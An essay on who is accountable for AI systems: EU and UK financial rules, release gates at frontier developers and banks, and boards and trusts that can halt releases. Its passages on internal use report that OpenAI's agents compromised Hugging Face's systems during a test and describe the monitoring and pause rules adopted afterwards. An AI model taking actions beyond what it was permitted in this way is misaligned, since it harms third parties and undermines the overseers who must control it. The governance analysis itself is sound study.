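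The start date for the high-risk duties is less settled than the dates for general-purpose models. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 for most of these duties, including those on credit scoring, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on any of these dates.

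The Act assigns duties to organisations and mostly leaves them to decide which of their managers will carry them out.

### Named executives in UK finance

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime assigns duties to individuals. It grew out of the work of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which found that executives had avoided blame for scandals by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regime began with banks in 2016 and expanded to most other financial firms in 2019.

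Each senior manager needs regulators' approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager personally, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had planned to put the burden of proof on managers but dropped the idea before it took effect.

DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus* explains that larger institutions must appoint managers who are personally accountable for particular functions. No senior manager role under the regime is specifically for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, in practice, responsibility for AI often falls to the chief operations function, which covers technology. Smaller firms have fewer senior manager roles, so whoever runs the part of the business that uses AI tends to be responsible for it.

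In the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), consultation respondents said that existing governance structures and the senior managers regime were sufficient to address AI risks. These respondents had an interest in avoiding new rules. The industry body TheCityUK later reported that its members wanted "targeted clarity" on how the regime applies when supply chains are complex and regulators have no authority over the technology providers.

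Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee were more critical in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (20 January 2026). They concluded that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, were not doing enough to manage AI risks. They wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 covering accountability and the "level of assurance expected from senior managers" for harm caused through AI, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports.

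Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that all three bodies denied taking a "wait and see" approach and said existing rules already applied to AI. The FCA then published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance in July, and Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presents it as following the MPs' criticism.

The FCA's guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), came out on 19 October and consists of examples of good and poor practice. Its three main subjects are governance and accountability, the treatment of consumers, and the ability to keep services running, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to a press release reproduced in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance*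 (2026). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that more than 200 firms had failings and that lawyers expect enforcement.

The guidance probably did not give the committee what it wanted. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Examples help a manager whose case resembles one of them, but the committee had asked the harder question of how much evidence a senior manager needs before relying on an AI system.

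In November the FCA followed up with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page for firms and technology providers that want to offer AI agents in finance. The FCA holds that obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers even when an agent does the work, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports.

### What personal liability does to managers

The best evidence on personal liability and outsourced technology comes from TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. Many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. TSB's parent company owned Sabis, the supplier that built and ran the system. In 2022 the FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

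The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly, which included checking whether Sabis was ready to run the system. A manager who buys an AI model is in much the same position. The case suggests that accepting a vendor's word that an update is safe will not protect that manager.

There is also some evidence that the regime changes behaviour more widely. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because firms were describing their own conduct to their supervisor and could not compare it with what would have happened without the regime.

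The duty to take reasonable steps can also encourage defensive paperwork. A manager who fears an investigation has good reason to collect signed reports, whether or not anyone reads them, and will collect more if the regulator gives credit for the number of documents. Useful records show what the manager asked, what the answer was, and what changed as a result or why nothing needed to change.

A company can also use a named executive as a scapegoat, as Thompson worries will happen to overseers who lack real authority. Written decision rights give some protection because they show who could have stopped the system. They also make it harder for a chief executive to make a decision and leave someone else to answer for it.

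Personal liability seems worthwhile for a few senior people who control budgets and can say no. It makes much less sense for the analyst who runs the model, who would mostly learn not to put doubts in writing. Fines under the regime have been rare even for executives, so its main effect probably comes from making people agree in advance on what each of them answers for.

### One chief AI officer or several owners

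A company could put a single executive, such as a chief AI officer or chief responsible AI officer, in charge of all this, as US federal agencies must. Everyone would then know whom to ask. One office can also keep the inventory and notice when several departments have bought the same faulty product. Without such an office, responsibility tends to scatter. WitnessAI cites a survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals in which privacy staff had the main responsibility for AI governance at some organisations, and legal or compliance staff had it at others.

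The case against making a chief AI officer answer for each system is that the officer usually does not run the business that uses it. A head of lending can stop using a credit model and return to manual decisions, at a cost to the lending budget. A chief AI officer who orders this spends someone else's money and may not understand the loan book. Worse, the head of lending may conclude that the AI officer is now responsible for the model. In UK finance this would be a mistake, because appointing a chief AI officer does not remove a senior manager's existing responsibilities.

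AI Forum New Zealand's *Establish AI Governance Ownership & Responsibilities* says that a central lead and spread-out ownership can both work, but that a central lead is better suited to larger organisations and spread-out ownership to smaller ones or those just starting with AI. This advice is sensible, but it is based on experience rather than a comparison of results.

A large company is better off splitting the work by type. Business executives own the risks of the systems they use. The chief AI officer keeps the inventory, sets common standards and reports systems without owners to the chief executive. If the chief AI officer also has targets for adopting AI, the chief risk officer should do the monitoring, for the same reason that the EU Code separates monitoring from the executives who run products.

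### A credit model changes after purchase

Suppose a lender buys a credit model from a vendor. The lender receives 1,000 applications a month, 100 of them from people who recently moved to the country. The model approves 60 of these 100 and 630 of the other 900, or 690 in total.

A year later the vendor updates the model and says in the release note that it is more accurate for people with short credit histories. Approvals for recent arrivals fall from 60 to 40, while approvals for everyone else rise from 630 to 650. The total is still 690, so the lender's monthly report looks normal.

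| Duty | Who held it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model before purchase | Head of model validation | Approved the original version and did not hear about the update |
| Keeping lending risk within limits | Head of consumer lending, the risk owner | Watched total approvals and losses, which had not changed |
| Keeping the software running | Head of technology | Installed the update and confirmed that it worked |
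| Checking for unfair results | Head of compliance | Had a yearly review planned for the spring |
| **Accepting or refusing vendor updates** | **Nobody** | **The new version went live before anyone compared results by group** |

Everyone in the table can say they did their job. The vendor can add, perhaps truthfully, that it tested the update and that overall accuracy improved. Under the EU Act, the vendor has duties as the provider and the lender has duties as the deployer, but neither set specifies which of the lender's managers should have read the release note. In the UK, the FCA could ask the senior manager in charge of lending what steps they took to supervise the vendor, and after the TSB case it would be a poor answer to say that nobody told them about the update.

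To close the gap, the lender could give the head of consumer lending the sole right to accept updates. The contract would require the vendor to give 30 days' notice and keep the old version available. During the notice period, the validation team would run both versions on the previous month's 1,000 applications and compare approvals by group, which would reveal the fall from 60 to 40 the same day.

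The head of lending would then have to decide how to respond. The fall may mean that the new version predicts missed payments better, but it may also amount to unlawful discrimination. The lender needs an explanation from the vendor before it rejects 20 more people a month.

This arrangement fails if the vendor runs the model on its own computers and changes it without notice. The lender can partly protect itself by running the same made-up applications through the model every day. If the answers change, the model has changed, and the head of lending can suspend automatic refusals until the vendor explains the change.

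## Deciding whether a system may be released

The vendor's update went live because the lender had no release gate, a point that a system may not pass until a named person or committee has approved it. People who want to launch a product and people who worry about its risks have to settle their disagreements at the gate, so its rules largely determine whose view prevails.

### What a gate needs

A company has to sort its systems by risk, because reviewing them all with equal care would waste most of its effort on harmless ones. A system's risk tier should depend on how bad a failure would be, how many people it would affect and how easily the company could undo it. An assistant that drafts internal emails might need only a manager's approval, while a model that decides who gets credit needs independent tests.

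Frontier developers sort models mainly by capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the features shared by the twelve policies it compares. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

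The company should then decide, before anyone sees results, what evidence it will require. The lender could have ruled that no group's approval rate may fall by more than five percentage points without an explanation. The update would have failed this test. Without such a rule, a manager who wanted the update could argue for it by pointing out that total approvals had not changed.

The rules also need to say who has to prove what. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against launching because cold might stiffen the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Their managers overruled them. Engineers later told the presidential commission that they had felt pressed to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements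 in California and the EU, describes a better default. OpenAI has treated some models as having passed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

One person or committee has to make the decision, and somebody outside the product team needs a right to object. The decider can ignore an objection that is only advice, but a veto lets the objector block a good product indefinitely with little personal consequence. A compromise is to let an objection delay the release until a more senior person answers it in writing, by a set deadline.

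Finally, the decider should record the reasons for the decision and the circumstances that would reopen it. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it writes a justification that includes foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For models covered by the EU AI Act, a serious incident, riskier uses, or further training that changes a model's abilities can trigger a new assessment. The lender's list might include a new version, a new group of customers, or losses above an agreed limit.

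### Internal use before release

Many release checks govern only customer access, but a model can do harm before any customer can use it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking skills. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it had not been monitoring every training run and internal use in which models had tools.

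OpenAI then stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The company also set a rule that works as a small internal gate. If the teams on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

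Written policies apply weaker safeguards to internal use of a model than to its public release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, covers internal models that pose much greater risks than earlier ones, including any that do large-scale research without human direction. But Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis after determining that a model poses such risks, so it does not have to publish before using the model.

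A frontier developer therefore needs at least three gates: before a risky training run, before staff can use the model widely, and before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) similarly divides its safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Ordinary companies face a similar problem when pilots begin before safety review. In 2024 Microsoft confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had reviewed the test. Pilots involve real users, so even a small trial should require approval, though the process can be simpler than for a full release.

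### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's decision process starts with automated tests, whose results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the remaining risks. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stricter conditions.

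The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may renew members' one-year terms. Leadership may decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decision.

The filibuster rule addresses a real problem, because a committee that could block a product by failing to meet would have a veto it didn't have to defend. But the rule goes further than that problem requires. OpenAI could instead give the group a deadline for its advice and make the chief executive explain in writing any decision to go ahead without that advice.

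OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm the rival's release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". The newer rule is more realistic about competition, but outsiders can no longer predict what OpenAI would refuse to release.

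The release of OpenAI's Astra model tested this process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. It had already paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

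The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and at first to give only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

But the announcement gave no pass mark, so a reader cannot tell whether 85% would also have been enough. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI already had a Critical model that it wanted to release, but it was still planning the update and so was still working out what such a model required.

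### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals pose similar risks anyway.

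Read literally, this gives the officer a veto, because both people have to approve. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and its governance section gives the officer no protection against dismissal. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release, but adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the company's share prospectus did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model.

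The consequences of failing the gate have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, careless ones may set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but companies can rarely be sure of that.

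Google DeepMind uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, a model that reaches a critical capability level becomes generally available only after the "appropriate corporate governance function" has judged the safety case adequate. An earlier version named several councils that might make that judgement. Version 3.0 also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

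Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025 and unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name, is clearer about who decides. Staff send a recommendation and the test results to the executive officers in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who approve or reject the recommendation. In it, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

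| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who may object | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The group, through its recommendation | The chief executive or delegate prevails unless the board steps in |
| Anthropic | Internal experts and reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of the two, by withholding approval | No published rule |
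| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Nobody named | No published rule |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers for AI governance, or delegates | Employees, through reporting channels | The executive officers prevail |

These gaps are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve companies' policies and found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto. Most policies also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Companies have reason to keep some discretion because nobody can foresee every danger, but they can specify whose decision prevails in a disagreement without knowing anything about future models.

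### How a bank approves a model

Banks have a longer tradition of asking someone other than the builder to approve a model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 for any quantitative model, from credit scores to estimates of trading losses. Under this guidance, people with no part in building or using a model, and no stake in the result, were generally supposed to validate it.

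On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically examine a model and get it changed where necessary. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. A validator who finds a serious error but cannot delay the launch lacks that standing.

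Suppose a large US bank wants to buy a credit model like the one in the earlier example. The head of consumer lending first states what the model is for. Validators who did not choose the product then check its design, data and assumptions, and compare its predictions with what past borrowers did. If the vendor refuses to share its code, the validators rely more on tests with the bank's own applicants. They report what the model does badly, and the head of consumer lending approves it for stated uses or rejects it. If the model is approved, the bank monitors its results and reviews it again before using it for a different kind of loan.

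Validation generally comes before first use, but the guidance allows exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need. In those cases, the bank should tell those affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. For example, the bank might let the credit model approve only small loans, require a person to check every refusal, and end the exception after 60 days.

The revision reduced the pressure on banks in several ways. The consultancy Management Solutions notes that the 2011 text set no size threshold, whereas the new one is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. Under the new text, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A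 separate department can still approve everything it sees, but an outsider can check who a validator reports to much more easily than how rigorous the review was.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still applies to older kinds of AI, such as most credit models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a forthcoming request for information on how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds. Until supervisors issue guidance on those kinds, a bank has to design its own release approval process for the systems its staff understand least. Effective challenge is a good place to start because it does not depend on the type of model.

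### Do gates cost more than they save?

Critics argue, with some evidence, that gates delay useful products and push impatient staff towards unapproved tools. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries for their 2024 Work Trend Index and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. However, Microsoft sells approved tools, and the figure doesn't show how many of these people had given up waiting for approval and how many had never asked.

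Research on ordinary software is less favourable to release gates. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) analysed surveys of software teams and found that teams that needed an outside manager or board to approve every change delivered more slowly, and their changes did not fail less often. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not associated with slower delivery, which is a good argument for risk tiers.

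Supporters of gates reply that finding a problem early is cheaper than repairing it later. Software engineers have said this for decades, but it is less certain than it sounds. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies and colleagues (2017) examined 171 software projects and found no consistent tendency for problems to take longer to fix the later they were found.

These studies measured the work of repairing software and left out the harm done to people before the repair. A bank can restore an old credit model in minutes, but it may take months to find and compensate the people it wrongly refused. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot get them back. The case for early review is therefore strong where harm is severe or hard to reverse, and weak for a drafting tool that staff can stop using at short notice.

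OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security controls, and it estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Building the controls earlier would still have taken resources, but OpenAI could have avoided stopping its work to add them.

A company can reduce review delays without lowering the standard. It can publish a list of approved tools, involve reviewers early in a product's design, and give them deadlines. For a low-risk system, a missed deadline can count as approval. For a high-risk system, the decision should then go to a senior executive. If a missed deadline counted as approval there too, the company could speed up releases by understaffing its review team.

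### Review staff inside product organisations

Interviews with people who did this work in the early 2020s suggest that their formal place in the process mattered less than what the company rewarded. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners. Many said their companies acted mainly under outside pressure, such as bad publicity, and judged staff by measures that gave little credit for preventing harm. It was often unclear who was accountable for the work.

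*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in organisations that prioritised product launches, and they found it hard to express ethical problems in the metrics managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues whose knowledge and goodwill they needed. Workers who raised problems took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised groups.

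Both studies are based on small groups of people who agreed to talk, and they predate the frontier developers' safety frameworks. Written thresholds should help reviewers, who can point to a failed test instead of arguing from principle, but they offer less protection against reorganisations. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies' policies did not describe a dedicated executive risk officer, who could protect such a team.

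### How gates fail

Release reviewers can complete all the right paperwork and still approve whatever the product team wants. A board member or auditor can look for signs of four kinds of failure.

Comparing dates shows whether someone set or changed the release criteria after the tests had run. Sometimes there is an honest reason for this, because tests can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research had become harder and more subjective than it would like. When a company has such a reason to change a criterion, it should keep the old one on record, report the result against it, and have someone outside the product team approve the new one.

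When a launch date is fixed in advance, delays in development shorten the time left for testing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a planned launch, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An auditor can look for this problem by comparing planned and actual testing time over several releases.

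Exceptions become normal when teams renew temporary permissions without new evidence, or when the company changes a rule to match what people already do. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had seen damage to the shuttle's booster seals on earlier flights and had come to accept it. In a much milder case, during the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit and then extended the limit to six months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, and its reason for the extension, that rushing makes tests worse, is plausible. But a company that relaxes a rule after failing to meet it should show that the old rule was wrong, not just inconvenient. Exceptions are easier to control if each has an owner and an expiry date and the company counts how many it renews.

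If reviewers have considered 200 systems and refused none, they may have no real power. But the reason may be that teams fix problems before they apply, or quietly withdraw bad proposals. The record should include withdrawals, delays and conditions as well as refusals. An auditor can then pick a few approved systems and ask the product teams what they changed because of the review.

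## Giving a board or trust the power to stop management

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, executives normally make the final decision to release a model. Only the board of directors, or whoever chooses the directors, ranks above them. To stop a release that the chief executive wants, a board needs:

- legal authority to halt it, not just to comment on it
- information from people other than the chief executive, such as risk staff, auditors and outside evaluators
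- members who do not gain or lose money when a launch slips
- enough expertise to recognise a weak safety test
- the ability to survive the reaction if employees, investors and customers side with the chief executive

Lawyers can draft the authority and much of the independence. They can do little about the reaction.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large US companies, are Delaware corporations. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company's business, so the directors can overrule the chief executive on any release. Directors of an ordinary corporation serve the company and its shareholders, and they generally have to justify caution as good for the business in the long run.

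A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. They can therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but the law does not specify how much lower. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic says it added a trust because the legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders.

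All Delaware directors also have a duty to stay informed about the company's central risks. The Delaware Court of Chancery set out this duty in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that prosecutors had investigated for paying doctors to refer patients. Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore its warnings. The judge wrote that a claim for breach of this duty is possibly the hardest in corporate law for a shareholder to win.

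*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors over failures of oversight. Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. The Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because the complaint described a board with no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule that managers had to report on it. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The company replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed directors on operations in general. The court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that made only ice cream. A similar suit over the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX settled for $237.5 million in 2021, which the directors' insurers paid.

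Dangerous capabilities look just as central to a frontier developer. But courts have mostly applied Caremark to companies that broke the law, and have been reluctant to extend it to business risks in general. New AI laws may narrow that gap. In California, for example, a developer can now be penalised for departing from its own published safety framework, so a board that never asks whether the company follows it is taking a legal risk. Even then, the duty is mainly to set up a way of hearing about danger and to take warnings seriously. Directors who listen to a warning, discuss it honestly and then approve a lawful release have probably met the duty.

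### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business. On 17 November four of the board's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they believed he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had clear legal authority, and the independent directors among them held no shares in the company.

Their decision lasted four days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt. Altman returned, and three of the four directors left the board.

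The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which drew on dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the previous directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that they had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without warning important stakeholders. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

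Trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary implies. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If Toner is right, the directors had no reliable way to find out about a dangerous product.

The crisis showed that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive can give a board very little power in practice. It is still unclear what would happen if a board held back one model and published the test results that worried it. That would be a much smaller step than dismissing a popular leader, and employees would have a reason to support it.

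### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board in May 2024. Altman was one of its first members but left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. By early 2025 the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

OpenAI's restructuring put this power at risk because the company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed for changes. Under the final arrangement of October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of it but appoints and can remove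 all its directors. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that it was unusual for a minority owner to have such oversight.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains the details that matter most for safety:

- The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
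- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair does not sit on the company's board but may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement.

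The duty to consider only the mission is much stricter than the balancing that an ordinary public benefit corporation must do. The agreement also gives an outsider some power over OpenAI, because California can sue the company for breaking it. However, advance notice is not a veto, and the attorney general would have to be willing to sue.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, treats the testimony as an encouraging sign. Few other frontier developers can cite anything comparable. But Kolter said that nobody had resisted, so these delays did not test whether the committee could overrule a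 chief executive who was determined to launch.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness, because the committee can intervene only if it knows enough about a problem. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, before there was any release to halt. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it, and OpenAI later took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it had the power to intervene. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs.

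Part-time directors need staff to look for such signs. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The agreement with California should make this easy to fix, because the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. However, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety, so he is unlikely to ask for many oversight staff.

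The two boards also have almost the same members. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted Kolter as the only nonprofit director who did not sit on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards in July, ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

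Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee that same month. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. His appointment meets Delaware's condition that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two nonprofit directors not sit on the company's board. California's wording differs slightly, requiring "at least one current" nonprofit director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.

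Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The committee therefore has at least one member who has the expertise to question a safety test and has publicly doubted the company's progress. OpenAI would find it awkward to ignore such a member, and even more awkward if the member resigned.

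### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. It is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a stated aim instead of for the benefit of particular people. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first and a majority later, as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust can now elect and remove four of seven directors.

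The trustees have no financial stake in the outcome. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no shares in the company. They also choose their own successors. In October the other trustees were Neil Shah, a global health expert, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, and one of the five seats was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. This criticism of the membership is reasonable, though trustees who choose directors need less technical knowledge than directors who have to judge a model.

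Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a special share that gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders while the founders agree. If the founders cannot form a majority, the special share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

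The Trust's majority on the board depends on a seat it does not firmly control. According to 凤凰网, a committee of the board can refuse the Trust's choice for one of its four seats and let employees decide by a vote. The same applies if the Trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. The Trust therefore firmly controls three seats, the founders control three, and the employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

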